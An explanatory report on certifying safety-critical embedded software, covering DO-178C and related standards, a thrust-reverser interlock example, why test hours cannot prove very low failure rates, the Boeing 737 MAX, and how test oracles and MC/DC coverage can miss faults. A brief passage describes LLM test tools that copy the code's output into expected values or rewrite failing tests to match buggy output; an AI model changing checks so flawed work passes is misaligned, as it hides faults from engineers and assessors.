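# Certification and test automation in safety-critical embedded systems

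## How safety-critical embedded software is approved

An embedded system, such as a brake controller, infusion pump or flight-control computer, is a computer built into a machine and tied to that machine's hardware and timing. It is safety-critical if its malfunction can kill or injure people. In many sectors, the maker may not sell or operate the product until an authority or accredited assessor certifies that it meets the sector's safety rules. In self-certification, the law lets the maker declare compliance itself.

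The decision to approve safety-critical embedded software rests on evidence about how people specified, built and tested it. Much of that evidence is test results and documents, which computers can produce easily and in bulk. Whether an assessor will accept evidence produced this way depends on how approval works.

### Why a desktop computer is not enough

*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) defines embedded systems by their strict limits on resources, timing and safety. Those limits make testing awkward. An embedded developer writes code on a host computer and compiles it for a different processor, and the program works through pins, registers and sensors that the host doesn't have. A web developer can usually run a program on much the same kind of machine as the one that will serve it.

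*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on 598 small programming tasks for common microcontrollers, with only a compiler for feedback. The code compiled in 99.7% of cases, but 19.9% of the compiled programs failed when they ran against emulated hardware. One task required a program to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient modes. The model set a wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is also the correct reading indoors with no ultraviolet source nearby, so the fault appeared only when the test supplied ultraviolet light.

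*An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes how engineers test control software in stages that come progressively closer to the real system. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the control software and the machine it controls are mathematical models. Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the software model with code that uses the same kind of arithmetic as the target processor. Processor-in-the-loop testing runs the compiled code on that processor. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, the last stage, connects the real control unit, with its drivers and operating system, to a device that simulates the brakes or the engine in real time.

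*Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (2026) lists hardware shortages and long lead times among the reasons why carmakers want virtual control units. Emulation has become good, and Zhao and colleagues' emulator agreed with physical hardware on 98.3% of the programs they sampled. That is excellent for finding bugs, but as final evidence for a brake controller it leaves doubt about the other 1.7%. It also leaves doubt about timing, which matters because the safety argument for a driver-assistance system depends on a guaranteed maximum delay from sensor to actuator. Simulation results can also vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how tiny differences in rounding and event order accumulate until the same test passes on one run and fails on the next.

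### One function from hazard to approval

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's airflow to slow an aircraft on the runway. On 26 May 1991, the left reverser of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed while the aircraft was climbing out of Bangkok. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died.

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had considered this failure and believed that pilots could handle it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, the aircraft stayed controllable in the certification flight test when a reverser was deployed at 220 knots with the engine at idle. Nobody had tested a deployment at high speed and high power, where the reversed air spilled over the wing and destroyed lift. Experience had also supported their belief. The FAA's 1994 task-force report counted about 200 in-flight deployments and linked only four accidents to them.

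The aircraft also had a kind of interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless set conditions hold. In flight, air/ground switches kept the reverser's hydraulic valve shut. But another safety feature could open the valve to retract a reverser that had crept out of position, and investigators found that certain electrical faults at that moment could cause the hydraulic pressure to extend the reverser instead. They never identified the component that failed.

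**The hazard determines the level of assurance required.** US rules that took effect on 24 September 2024 require system safety assessments for equipment such as flight controls and powerplants, according to AIN's *FAA Advisory Circular Addresses Unwanted Reverse Thrust* (2024). For thrust reversers meant only for use on the ground, the FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024) describes two main routes to compliance. The manufacturer can show either that the aircraft remains controllable after an in-flight reversal, or that an unwanted reversal is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from any single failure. The second route requires assessing every connected system, including the signals that indicate thrust-lever position and whether the aircraft is on the ground.

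The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) bases how often a failure may occur on its severity. The last column of the table below adds the matching software level, aviation's version of a criticality level, which sets how much evidence the developer must produce.

| Failure condition | Effect on occupants | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
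| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, uses a rough calculation to explain the strictest figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions per aircraft. For none of them to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

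The probabilities apply to the failure condition, and the software is assigned a level instead. For a simple device, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find design errors. Complex systems have too many states for that, so it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing that is more rigorous where failure would be worse. In aviation, the usual guide to that process is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A software, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D, by Rushby's count. An unwanted reversal that the pilots cannot control is catastrophic, so this report treats the interlock software as Level A.

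**The requirement.** A much simplified interlock can stand in for the real thing:

> Deploy only if weight is on the wheels (W) and either the pilot's lever (L) or the maintenance switch (M) is on.

The maintenance switch lets mechanics work the reverser on a parked aircraft. Reviewers check the requirement before anyone writes code. A project record reproduced in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows them checking, among other things, that the requirement is accurate, verifiable, compatible with the target computer and traceable to the system requirement above it. Traceability means recorded links in both directions between requirements, code, tests and results.

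Software that never deploys the thrust reverser would satisfy the "only if" requirement, even though the reverser helps an aircraft stop on a wet runway. The specification therefore needs a second requirement that the reverser deploy when the conditions hold. It also needs details such as what the software should do when the left and right wheel sensors disagree.

**The code.** With both requirements in place, the decision fits on one line:

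`deploy = W && (L || M);`

Three on/off inputs give eight combinations, three of which allow deployment: weight on wheels with only the lever on, only the switch on, or both on.

A requirements-based test takes its inputs and expected result from the written requirement, not the code. For example, a test might simulate an aircraft in the air with the pilot pulling the lever and the maintenance switch off, and check that the reverser stays shut. At Level A, the developer must also show that the tests exercise the code's structure thoroughly, as measured by modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and someone other than the author must check much of the work.

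Even if all eight combinations pass on a desktop computer, the aircraft can still be dangerous. Suppose the wheel sensor gives a low voltage when the wheels carry weight, and the driver software reads low as "off". The logic is correct, but W is true in the air and false on the ground. A test that sets W directly in memory bypasses the driver and can't detect this error, but a test on a rig that feeds the real input pin will detect it on the first run, provided the rig imitates the sensor correctly.

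DO-178C specifies what a developer must achieve but not how (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*), so the developer begins with a plan for meeting each objective. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the developer submits a small set of documents and must produce the rest on request. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three roles: developers produce the evidence, evaluators check it at four stages of the project, and the authority oversees the evaluators. In the United States, many of those evaluators are employees of the manufacturer whom the FAA has authorized to act on its behalf.

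The interlock software does not receive its own certificate. Authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft or engine, because the same code can be harmless in one installation and catastrophic in another.

### Five standards and their legal force

Other sectors follow the same process under different standards. The five standards below all grade software by the harm it could do and call for more evidence at higher grades, but they differ in who makes the final decision.

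| Standard | Sector | Criticality levels | Who decides | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | A (highest) to E | The aviation authority, when it approves the aircraft or engine | Accepted means of compliance |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | ASIL A to D (highest) | The manufacturer and its safety assessors; in Europe an approval authority also reviews certain electronic systems | Voluntary |
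| IEC 61508 | Industrial plant | SIL 1 to 4 (highest) | The equipment maker or plant operator, often with an accredited assessor | Voluntary, though contracts often demand it |
| EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 | Rail | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 (highest) | An independent assessor for the software; a rail authority for the train | Voluntary, and widely accepted as evidence under European rail rules |
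| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to C (highest) | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in Europe usually a notified body, an assessor that a government has designated | Voluntary; the FDA formally recognises it |

Level A is the most demanding grade in aviation, but Class A is the least demanding in medicine. The grades also depend on different factors. A carmaker sets an ASIL based on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. A medical device manufacturer looks mainly at the worst injury the software could contribute to.

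None of the five is a law, but they are not entirely optional either. The regulation requires safety, and an "accepted means of compliance" is a way of showing it that the authority has said in advance it will accept. The FAA's circular on DO-178C is explicitly not mandatory, but an applicant who adopts it must follow it in all applicable respects. Its counterpart from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires applicants who prefer another method to show an equivalent level of software safety and get the method approved.

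The laws behind the standards differ more than the standards do:

- **Aircraft type certification.** The authority examines the design before the aircraft enters service. It agrees with the manufacturer at the outset which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance, and it or its delegates follow the software work as it proceeds.
- **European vehicle type approval.** A carmaker also needs approval before sale, from the authority of an EU member state, and that approval then holds across the Union. A technical service tests the vehicle and examines the safety documents for systems such as steering and braking.
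- **US vehicle self-certification.** The manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The road-safety regulator does not approve the design before sale. It tests vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.
- **Medical premarket review.** The scrutiny depends on the risk. In the United States many simple devices need no review at all. The maker of a typical infusion pump must show the FDA that the pump is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the riskiest devices need a full approval based on their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. In Europe a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices.

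The same brake controller can need an authority's approval in Germany but not in the United States. Approval rules also affect the use of a fully automated pipeline, a chain of tools that generates and runs the tests, evaluates the results, writes the documents and releases the software with no human check. In the United States, a carmaker would not need a regulator's approval to use one before the cars went on sale, but an aircraft manufacturer would have to persuade the authority to accept it at the planning stage.

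### Five tasks for automation

Under any of these regimes, a manufacturer needs certification credit, which is acceptance that an activity or its output satisfies a requirement of the standard. A tool can save weeks of work without earning any credit. The pipeline contains five tasks, each with a different constraint, so whether automation can earn credit has to be judged separately for each task.

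Running tests is the easiest step to automate, and test rigs have long run overnight unattended. But engineers have to be able to trust the equipment. If a faulty rig reports that the thrust reverser stayed shut when it opened, every later step will rely on that wrong result. Engineers must either check the tool's output or qualify the tool, which means having evidence that they can rely on it for that use.

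Automatically generated tests count toward certification only if they are linked to a requirement. A tool can read `W && (L || M)` and produce inputs that exercise all of it within seconds. If the programmer had typed `W || (L && M)` by mistake, the tool would exercise that expression just as fully, because it has no requirement to check the code against.

A person or program, called the test oracle, must then decide whether each result is correct. A script can do this for the interlock because the requirement specifies the correct result in every case. If the requirement is that a car should brake smoothly, a person must first define "smoothly" in numbers.

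A trace report must match what happened, and a review record has value only if a competent person other than the author did the review. Meeting these conditions is usually harder than writing the documents. Software can assemble a trace report from stored data, but it can also fill in a review record when no such review took place.

Release is the last step, and it requires approval. An approval covers a baseline, which is the identified and frozen set of software, documents and tools that the assessor accepted. A pipeline can copy a new version of the interlock to every aircraft in a fleet in an afternoon, but those aircraft will not match the approved design until someone with the legal authority accepts the change.

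## Why passing many tests is not enough

The usual argument for requiring more than tests is that some failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing cannot show that a failure is that rare. Approval must therefore also rest on how people made and checked the software. Test rigs already run overnight unattended, but by this argument, running the interlock for millions of hours without a failure would not justify skipping most of the reviews and documents.

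The claim about testing is mostly arithmetic and is well supported. The conclusion is less well supported because it assumes that the work the standards require makes software fail less often, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Why one in a billion

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours is consistent with the accident record. The generation of airliners before heavy use of software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Rushby divides that rate of one per ten million hours among 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which allows each condition one failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of suffering the failure at least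 once in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive for one critical system among many.

People disagree about whether the required failure rate of one in a billion applies to software. DO-178C explicitly does not translate software levels into failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if a risk analysis requires that rate, it must cover all causes of failure, including design faults. They seem right, because a thrust reverser that deploys in flight is equally dangerous whether a logic error or a broken wire caused it.

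Sometimes designers can avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, safety-critical software was credited with no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and separate protection systems had to provide the rest of the required reliability. A realistic test campaign of about 46,000 failure-free demands would support that figure with 99% confidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that where reliability can be measured, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But flight controls work continuously, and an aircraft in the air has no safe shutdown state.

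### What the hours add up to

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). After a clean run of T hours, an engineer wants to say with confidence C that the rate is below some bound. The bound is the rate at which a clean run that long would have had a chance of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving gives:

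λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

Showing with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. A thousand rigs running day and night log about 8.8 million hours a year, so they would need 525 years. At 95% confidence, they would still need about 340 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial standard IEC 61508 that lists the same 4.6 billion hours for the standard's highest level.

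| Tolerable failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | On 1,000 rigs | On 1,000,000 simulated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 460,000 | 19 days | 28 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 46 million | 5 years | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 4.6 billion | 525 years | 6 months |

The last column assumes that each copy runs at normal speed. Nobody will build a million rigs, but a rich company could rent enough computers to run a million simulated copies and accumulate the required hours. Those hours count as evidence only if the inputs are realistic, the test oracle never accepts a failure as correct, and the software does not change during testing.

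Realistic inputs are the hardest to guarantee. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then failed on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each adds up to a million hours, but no copy has run for longer than an hour. All million copies would pass even if the program had a counter that overflowed on the second day of running.

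A simulator contains only what its builders knew to put in. One built on what Boeing believed before the Lauda Air crash would have shown pilots coping with a thrust reverser that deployed in flight, and running it for another billion hours would not have exposed the mistake.

Eight tests completely cover the interlock's one line of logic, but testing can't completely cover the code around it, which depends on memory, timing and imperfect sensors.

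### Ways around the arithmetic

Software becomes more reliable as developers find and fix faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) estimated how much testing this would take to reach very high reliability, extrapolating from data on six experimental programs. In one program, removing the first few bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. To reach a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs, the estimated time for the last such bug to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

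Faults that show up often get fixed early, so the ones that remain rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

Redundancy seems to help somewhat, but it does not remove the testing problem. In this approach, three teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent,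 because people find the same parts of a problem hard. To prove that a particular set of versions almost never fails together, an engineer needs the same impossible number of test hours.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 months of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

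### Counting what engineers already know

The calculation so far doesn't account for the program's history. In practice, an assessor knows who wrote the program, who reviewed it and how the team's earlier products behaved. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include that knowledge in a prior belief about the failure rate, then update the belief as test results come in.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence failure-free testing can justify. For someone who starts with no opinion, t hours without failure justify only a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, someone must have more or less believed that figure before the testing began. A team's good record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, their formula puts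 the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98.

Later work asks an easier question, which is how much risk people accept when a new system starts operating. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that an assessor is 99% sure that a system's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per use. In case the claim is wrong, the assessor trusts only a much weaker bound of 10⁻³. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most:

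0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is ten thousand times worse than the official claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so making the official claim stricter would change almost nothing.

If testing could support a fallback bound of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³, the result would drop to about 10⁻⁷. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, argue more generally that evidence for even a modest fallback claim improves what an assessor can say about early operation. Large automated test campaigns are well suited to producing such evidence. They are much better at ruling out badly flawed software than at proving that software is nearly perfect.

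Accident-free service then slowly improves the estimate. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 80% sure of a 10⁻⁵ bound needs 1,000 accident-free missions before believing 10⁻⁴. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, says aircraft certification works this way in practice, and credits the idea to Strigini and Povyakalo. A new type enters service in small numbers, so flight tests only have to justify the first six months or so. Accident-free service in those months justifies the next six, with more aircraft, and the authority can ground the fleet if something goes wrong.

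Daniels and Tudor reject most of this. They argue that software has no failure rate in the way a bearing does, and that the models give false reassurance. The Bayesian calculation doesn't justify approval by test volume either, because it requires strong confidence before the first flight, and most of that has to come from how people designed, reviewed and analysed the software.

### Whether the standards work

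The remaining question is whether following a standard justifies the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that aviation authorities required a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could prove it, and adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification" instead.

Two decades later, Graydon and Holloway still found little compelling evidence that safety standards work, and no agreement on what "work" would mean. Their paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, reports on a 2014 workshop that NASA researchers organised to find out how to test a safety standard. A standard might make errors rarer, teach good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or just give assessors the leverage to demand changes. Several participants thought that the best teams would go on building safe software without the standards.

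One way to test whether the extra work for higher criticality levels does any good would be to compare the number of dangerous faults in software built to higher and lower levels. If the work helps, software built to the higher levels should have fewer. The companies hold these data but mostly don't publish them.

Defenders of DO-178B point to aviation's safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, notes that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because of a software failure, and calls this both comforting and surprising. Daniels repeated the point on a safety engineers' mailing list on 26 October 2018, citing more than 25,000 jet airliners. Martyn (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, answered that avionics makers have unusually strong economic reasons to go well beyond the standard, so the standard may not be what explains the record.

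The operating record also provides less evidence than it seems to. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take about 61 years to log 4.6 billion hours, and they don't all run the same program. Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software, and guesses that the true failure rate of recent flight software is around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. A rate of 10⁻⁷ is very good, but it is still a hundred times higher than the target.

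Rushby still thinks that DO-178B worked, for reasons that go well beyond the text of the standard. The industry investigates every accident and revises its rules based on what it learns. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. A small number of experienced companies build their systems, aircraft manufacturers supervise those suppliers closely, and the FAA's delegates inside the companies know the products in detail. But Rushby worries that outsourcing is weakening some of these protections.

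The most specific evidence in favour of DO-178 comes from the kinds of failures that occur in flight software. According to Rushby, essentially all of them stem from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. Graydon (2023), in *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, agrees that in accidents the software usually did what its specification said. On a Boeing 777, the fault-management logic put an accelerometer back into use that it had already identified as faulty. On an Airbus A330 in 2020, rudder movements at touchdown caused all three main flight computers to drop out. If DO-178 had no effect, ordinary coding mistakes should also appear in reports of such failures, but they don't.

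That is decent evidence that the whole package catches coding errors, but it doesn't show which parts of the package catch them. This is a problem for automation. Daniels warns that as long as nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could stop doing something that matters. A company that replaces a tedious manual review with a tool may or may not be removing the step that was finding the faults.

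### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, three days after Daniels's mailing-list message, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in each a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The reading indicated a dangerously high angle, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

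No public investigation has traced either Boeing 737 Max crash to a coding error. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, described four possible mistakes in how Boeing developed the software, but they worked from outside the company, using public statements. As far as anyone has shown, the software met its requirements, which allowed it to rely on one sensor and activate repeatedly.

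So a requirements-based test that fed in a high angle of attack and checked that MCAS pushed the nose down would have passed. An automated pipeline could repeat that test a billion times with the same result.

This failure wasn't especially rare, so the statistical limit doesn't explain why testing missed it. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft had been in service, for less than two years. Even if all of them had flown 3,000 hours a year for two full years, they would have logged 2.4 million hours in total, which puts the crash rate at one per 1.2 million hours or higher. The tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure is about 800 times lower. A modest number of simulator sessions with a failed sensor, realistic alarms and unprepared pilots might well have exposed the danger, but somebody had to think of running them. Graydon argues that manufacturers can't afford to test every crew reaction with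 pilots in a simulator, and that engineers therefore need to know beforehand which situations matter.

Boeing's safety analysis should have identified this hazard. According to The Asterisk's *The MCAS safety analysis*, a secondary source, the analysis Boeing submitted described MCAS as able to move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees and do so repeatedly. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it, much as it had with the thrust reverser before 1991.

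The case therefore counts against the approval process more than against software testing. The design got past reviews, delegates and an authority before it carried passengers. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, adds that government agencies, academics and the standards community knew about weaknesses in the assessment methods before the accidents. Building confidence step by step from early service also failed, because it depends on somebody stopping when a surprise occurs, and the fleet kept flying for 132 days after the first crash.

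Whether the two crashes count against aviation's software record depends on how software failure is defined. Rushby calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had. MCAS may well have been correct. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed what the software was required to do. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

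## Expected results and code coverage

MCAS had a bad requirement, so tests based on that requirement would have passed. Tests based on the code can also pass when the requirement is good and the code is wrong, because their expected results come from the code. Safety standards therefore call for tests based on requirements, and use code coverage to check how thorough those tests are. Tools can now generate tests that reach high coverage within minutes, and several studies have measured how well such tests find faults.

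### Where the expected result comes from

Many requirements-based tests use normal inputs, such as a pilot pulling the lever after landing. DO-178C also calls for robustness tests, which check that the software handles abnormal inputs. For the interlock, a robustness test might set the left wheel sensor to "on the ground" and the right one to "in the air". An engineer can write that test only if the specification states what the reverser should do when the sensors disagree.

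The test oracle, which decides whether a result is correct, can be a value in a table, a script or an engineer looking at a plot. Its standard of correctness has to come from somewhere other than the program under test. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which an LLM breaks this rule when writing a test for a function that converts a raw sensor reading into a temperature. The test calls the function with a reading of 1000, calls it again with the same reading to get the expected temperature, and checks that the two results match. If the conversion were 40 degrees out, both results would be wrong by the same amount and the test would still pass.

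Seres works for Astra Labs, which develops AI tools for this market, and the example is an illustration rather than a recorded failure. A competent reviewer would catch the error. Reviewers would find it harder to catch a tool that runs the function once, gets 253, and writes 253 into the test as the expected value, because an engineer who had worked out the answer from the sensor's data sheet would have written the same line.

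Suppose a programmer has coded the interlock as `(W && L) || M`. With the aircraft in the air and the maintenance switch on, the faulty code deploys the reverser. A tool that records the code's behaviour will record "deploy" as the expected result, so the test will pass while the fault remains and fail as soon as someone corrects it.

Recorded outputs are still useful for regression testing. If engineers trust the current version, they can use its outputs to check whether a later change has altered its behaviour. But those outputs are not evidence that the current version meets its requirements.

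*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, describes less obvious ways that LLMs can also copy the code's behaviour. If a model writes a function's description by reading buggy code, tests based on that description inherit the bug, even if the model that writes them never sees the code. Automatic test repair has a similar risk. Many tools run each new test and revise it if it fails, which is harmless when the test has a typing error or lacks a setup step. But if the test failed because the program is wrong, and the tool replaces the expected value with the program's actual output, the test no longer reveals the bug.

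An oracle can also be correct but incomplete. Liang and colleagues imagine a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorted copy can run every line of the function without detecting that the function also scrambles the original.

*Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) defines a "test vector" as a set of inputs alone and a "test case" as a set of inputs with an expected result. According to the paper, DO-178C allows people and tools to derive test cases from requirements, but forbids them to reach full coverage by blindly generating test vectors from the code.

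### What coverage measures

A coverage tool inserts markers into the code, runs the tests and records which markers the program reached, but not whether the results were right.

The three usual measures differ mainly in how they treat decisions. A decision is a true-or-false expression such as `W && (L || M)`. Its conditions are the parts that can't be split further, here W, L and M.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for the interlock | DO-178C requires it at | ISO 26262 highly recommends it at |
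|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 | Levels A, B and C | ASIL A and B |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 | Levels A and B | ASIL B, C and D (as branch coverage) |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition changes the outcome on its own | 4 | Level A | ASIL D |

The last column follows Nellis and colleagues. ISO 26262 also recommends each measure, less strongly, at the ASILs not listed.

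Any single test runs the interlock's one line and so achieves full statement coverage. Decision coverage takes two tests, for example one with all three inputs on and one with all three off. Both tests would pass whether the programmer had written "and" or "or" between the conditions, so they are a weak check of the logic.

MC/DC is more demanding. For each condition, the tests must include two sets of inputs that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. With the inputs written in the order W, L, M, four tests are enough for the interlock:

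- **W:** 110 deploys the reverser and 010 doesn't.
- **L:** 110 deploys it and 100 doesn't.
- **M:** 101 deploys it and 100 doesn't.

The number of tests MC/DC requires grows in proportion to the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions needs about 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. This saving makes MC/DC attractive, but it can miss faults because most combinations go untested.

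The table below compares the requirement, `W && (L || M)`, with the faulty code, `(W && L) || M`.

| WLM | Situation | Required result | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | On the ground, lever on | Deploy | Deploy |
| 010 | In the air, lever on | Stay shut | Stay shut |
| 100 | On the ground, both switches off | Stay shut | Stay shut |
| 101 | On the ground, maintenance switch on | Deploy | Deploy |
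| 001 | In the air, maintenance switch on | Stay shut | **Deploy** |
| 011 | In the air, both switches on | Stay shut | **Deploy** |

The first four tests pass on both versions, and they give full MC/DC on both because the same three pairs work for each. A report on the faulty code would therefore show 100% MC/DC and no failures, even though the thrust reverser opens in flight whenever the maintenance switch is on.

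Replacing 010 with 001 exposes the fault, because the test at 001 fails on the faulty code. The new set still gives full MC/DC on the correct code, since 001 and 101 differ only in W. On the faulty code, the coverage tool would also report a gap, because only the pair 110 and 010 can show the effect of W in the faulty expression.

A test generator that works from the faulty code cannot determine which tests will reveal the fault. To reach full MC/DC with four tests, it must use 110, 010 and 100, plus either 101 or 011. Both choices give the same coverage, but only 011 can reveal the fault, and only if its expected result comes from the requirement.

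### Tests generated for coverage alone

The interlock shows that full coverage can miss a dangerous fault, but not how often that happens in real software. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues measured this on seven systems. Four were Rockwell Collins avionics systems: two parts of a cockpit display manager, and the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system. The others were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station and two parts of an infusion pump.

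The researchers made 250 mutants of each system, which are copies with one small fault each, such as a changed operator. They scored a set of tests by the share of mutants it detected. They used the unaltered program as the reference for correct behaviour, but a real project has no such reference.

The study generated its tests with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states for one that breaks a stated rule. Each rule was that no input could reach a particular coverage goal, so each counterexample the checker found became a test. The study then reduced these tests to small suites with the same coverage and compared each suite with random tests of the same total length.

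They also compared two oracles. One checked only the system's outputs, which is the usual practice, and the other checked every internal variable as well. The table shows the median share of mutants found with the output-only oracle. It includes Observable MC/DC, a stricter measure explained below.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Generated for Observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
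|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

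On all four avionics systems, the suites generated for MC/DC found 7% to 48% fewer faults than random suites of equal size. Suites generated for decision coverage did even worse. The paper's introduction gives the largest shortfall as 40.6%, but its detailed results include one of 59.2%, for decision coverage on the first part of the cockpit display.

Random testing isn't a good alternative in general. It found only 2% of the faults in the docking system, where large parts of the code become active only after a particular sequence of inputs. Generated tests did much better there and on the infusion pump, but they still missed more than half of the faults when they targeted MC/DC.

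The main reason for the poor results on avionics is that the generator did just enough to reach each goal. Its tests were often only one or two steps long and left most inputs at zero or false. Suppose the interlock's result feeds into a second line:

`open_valve = deploy && pressure_ok;`

A tool can cover the first line without setting `pressure_ok`, so it leaves that input false. The valve then stays shut whatever the first line computes. If the oracle checks only the valve, the test passes even when `deploy` is wrong. Random tests vary all the inputs and run for longer, so a wrong value is more likely to reach an output.

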